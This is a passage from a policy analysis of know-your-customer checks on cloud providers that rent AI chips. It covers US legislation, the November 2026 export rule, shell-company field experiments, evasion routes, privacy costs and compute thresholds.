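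In June Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, introduced a weaker measure called the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS' *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). That might encourage companies to share suspicions they already had, but those that never checked would have nothing to report.

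The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS treat remote access to controlled chips as an export, even if the chips were in the United States. The bill would not itself ban any rentals. If BIS used the new power, Tan explains, providers would have to verify that their buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed. Companies that failed to do so could face civil or criminal penalties.

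An earlier version of the bill passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, and the current one had not become law by early December 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reported on December 9 that Chinese companies could still use Nvidia chips in US data centres, as they could under Biden. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it, unless the annual defence bill achieves some of the same aims.

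Supporters of cloud controls think it makes little sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow its rental. Tan also gives reasons to wait before cutting off access. Once the US cuts off access, it can no longer threaten to do so, and China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths. US intelligence agencies may also learn something about Chinese companies' work as long as those companies use US clouds. Unlike a complete ban, an identity check would preserve that source of information.

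### Checks outside the United States

The November 2026 rule on remote access already requires many foreign data centres to do part of a KYC check, because they must find out where their large customers' parent companies are based. BIS says the rule is meant to bring the protections for remote access into line with those for physical shipments. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule still applies to US chips built into foreign-made servers.

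The law firm also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they supply to Chinese and other restricted customers from the rest, which would make it easier to audit how much those customers use. But the rule gives a data centre no reason to investigate a criminal group from, say, Europe. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule greatly narrows BIS's old exemption for cloud services without abolishing it.

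The EU and Asia seem to have no close equivalent to the US proposal. The EU's AI Act places its duties on the companies that develop and use AI systems, and does not require cloud providers to find out who is training a model. China's Cybersecurity Law requires real-name registration for network access and some other online services, but it was not designed to find large training runs. Compute Forecast's *Singapore's AI Data Center Standard*, an opinion article, presents Singapore's licensing of AI data centres as a model for other countries. Such a licence would help with identity checks only if it also required the data centre's operator to identify its tenants.

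### What happened when researchers asked for anonymous companies

Nobody appears to have published a field test of identity checks at cloud providers. The closest evidence comes from Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012), who tested firms that set up companies for other people. International standards require these firms to identify their customers. In *Global Shell Games*, the researchers posed as consultants who wanted to form a company confidentially, and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries.

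The researchers assigned different emails to firms at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. Some emails came from an apparently ordinary customer, while others suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the identity rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

In 48% of replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the rules and penalties made no difference, but firms were much less likely to demand certified documents when the customer offered extra money. Hints of terrorism made firms less likely to reply or to offer an anonymous company, but they generally paid surprisingly little attention to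 obvious risks.

At these rates, a customer could get around the rules just by contacting several firms. If three firms replied, and each had an independent 48% chance of not asking for proper identification, the chance that at least one did not ask would be 86% (1 − 0.52^3).

The 48% figure probably overstates how many firms would have completed the sale without a check, because the experiment measured replies to emails and a firm could still have asked for documents later. It also gives no information about the firms that never replied.

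The same researchers later tested banks. For *Banking Bad?*, they set up shell companies, used them to ask banks around the world about opening accounts, and varied how risky the customer looked. The apparent risk had little effect on the banks' responses. Banks have had KYC duties for much longer than cloud providers, so the result is discouraging for any system that relies on companies to recognise risky customers.

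### How far the results apply to cloud providers

A cloud provider has several advantages over the firms in the shell-company experiment. A company that wants thousands of chips has to talk to sales and technical staff over weeks, and the provider wants to know that it will be paid. A customer also has far fewer providers to try. If ten providers could supply a particular cluster, and each accepted a false identity 5% of the time, a customer who tried all ten would have a 40% chance of success. With three providers, the chance would be 14%.

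An offer of extra money made firms less careful, even though the fee for setting up a company is usually modest. A cloud provider would have far more at stake, since turning away the customer in the earlier example would lose it about $20 million. The firms' lack of response to a mention of penalties is less worrying, because an email from a stranger is very different from a visit by a regulator. Banks did change their behaviour after the Bank of Boston was fined.

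The experiment's most direct lesson is that a front company can have a genuine certificate of incorporation even if the firm that set it up never found out who owned it. A cloud provider that checked only whether the customer existed as a company would accept such a company.

Ownership registers were meant to fill this gap. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule requiring companies to report their owners from January 2024 would help. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the rule now covers only some foreign companies. The EU's Court of Justice ended general public access to ownership registers in 2022 on privacy grounds. A provider may therefore have to rely on what a customer says about its owners, which is the information a front company has most reason to falsify.

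Nvidia's quick approval of Megaspeed suggests that checks in the chip trade can be superficial too. A regulator could measure how common such failures are among cloud providers by repeating the email experiment with fictitious customers who ask for a large cluster. The regulator would also need to follow some applications through to a draft contract, because a first reply reveals little.

### What KYC would change for each route

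The effect of a KYC rule depends on how a secret developer gets its chips. The table is based on a rule that would require US cloud providers to identify all customers above some threshold, including Americans, and check their beneficial owners.

| Route | What KYC would change | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rental | Makes it more expensive and risky, because the customer has to identify itself or lie | Runs below the threshold |
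| Front company | Helps if the provider traces the owner and the money | Owners who hide behind someone else's name |
| Reseller | Helps if the reseller has to check its own customers | Resellers that don't check |
| Stolen account | Very little at sign-up, because the real customer has already passed | A thief whose use looks normal |
| Smuggled chips | Nothing | The whole route |
| Foreign provider | Nothing, unless its own country or a US chip licence requires a check | Most customers other than Chinese companies |

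KYC would be most effective against those who would otherwise rent directly, such as a criminal group with a few million dollars. Some criminals might steal accounts instead. The name on a stolen account would be genuine, so providers would have to rely on billing alerts and signs such as a login from an unfamiliar place.

A large company can afford lawyers, subsidiaries and a respectable intermediary, so only a good ownership check would affect it. If it pays an unrelated company to sign the contract, the payments are probably a better clue to the real customer than the ownership papers.

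A state that owns its chips or a company with its own data centre does not need a cloud provider. Egan and Heim raise the possibility of extending the scheme to hardware sellers and to developers that use their own chips, but leave the details to later research.

### Privacy and cost

A full check collects sensitive information that a thief could misuse. Egan and Heim's list includes the home addresses, dates of birth and identity numbers of a company's owners and senior staff. They argue that large companies have already given much of this information to their banks, and that the check doesn't require access to code or data. This argument is convincing for a few dozen customers with multimillion-dollar contracts, but much less so for the Commerce proposal, which would collect personal information from every foreign student who opened a free account.

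Providers would also have to share some information to find a customer who had split a training run among them. They could limit what they disclose by using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the others. Because these exchanges could raise antitrust problems, Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance or Congress to protect the exchanges by law.

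Identity checks can be expensive for banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They expect checks on computing customers to cost much less, because in 2023 only a few customers and a few large providers would have been affected. Since then, many smaller companies with fewer lawyers and compliance staff have begun renting out AI chips.

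A threshold protects small providers better than an exemption based on their size, because a secret developer could rent from the exempt providers. Suppose a thorough check costs $10,000. That is five times the bill of a customer who spends $2,000, but only 0.5% of a $2 million rental, which is enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. A small provider with a $2 million customer can afford to investigate it. Under the Commerce proposal, resellers could also adopt their supplier's programme instead of designing their own.

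### Customers who move abroad

Customers might respond to US checks by moving to foreign clouds. Egan and Heim acknowledge this risk, especially for customers who care about privacy. In the long run, they want an international body to set common standards, as the Financial Action Task Force does for banks. The US could withhold chips from countries that refused to join, though Egan and Heim would rather begin with diplomacy.

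The November rule uses this leverage to control access by Chinese companies, making it less useful for them to move to another US-supplied data centre. Tan warns that foreign governments will resent US rules for computing in their countries. Tan also doubts that BIS has enough staff, since US government auditors have found that it already struggles to enforce the hardware controls. Providers would therefore have to do much of the work, and BIS would have little time to test their checks.

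A legitimate company probably won't move a large project abroad to avoid a few forms. The customers most likely to leave are those who can't pass an identity check, and they might accept a higher price or a worse cluster. The check would then make a secret run more expensive or less efficient, but the US might lose all visibility into it.

### Where to set the threshold

Egan and Heim's original threshold would now be too high for some purposes. DeepSeek-V3's training took about a sixth as much compute as GPT-4's, so a customer who rented chips for such a run would not have faced a full check. Egan and Heim anticipated that better algorithms would weaken a fixed threshold and recommended regular reviews, though they thought better defences against misuse could sometimes justify a higher threshold.

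If regulators lowered the threshold to 10^24 FLOP, providers would have to check anyone who spent about $2 million on H100s, including many companies that only run finished models. A threshold based on chips would apply sooner, because a provider would know on the first day that a customer had the roughly 760 H100s in the November rule. Those chips would need 38 days to do 10^24 FLOP.

Egan and Heim suggest a light check for all customers and a thorough one for the largest. Tan proposes audits above a certain amount of compute and strict checks on known Entity List companies regardless of how much they use. A tiered system makes a mistake in setting the main threshold less serious, because the provider would still have a name and a payment record for a customer just below it. Those records would not stop a covert training run, but investigators could use them to find the customer's other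 accounts.
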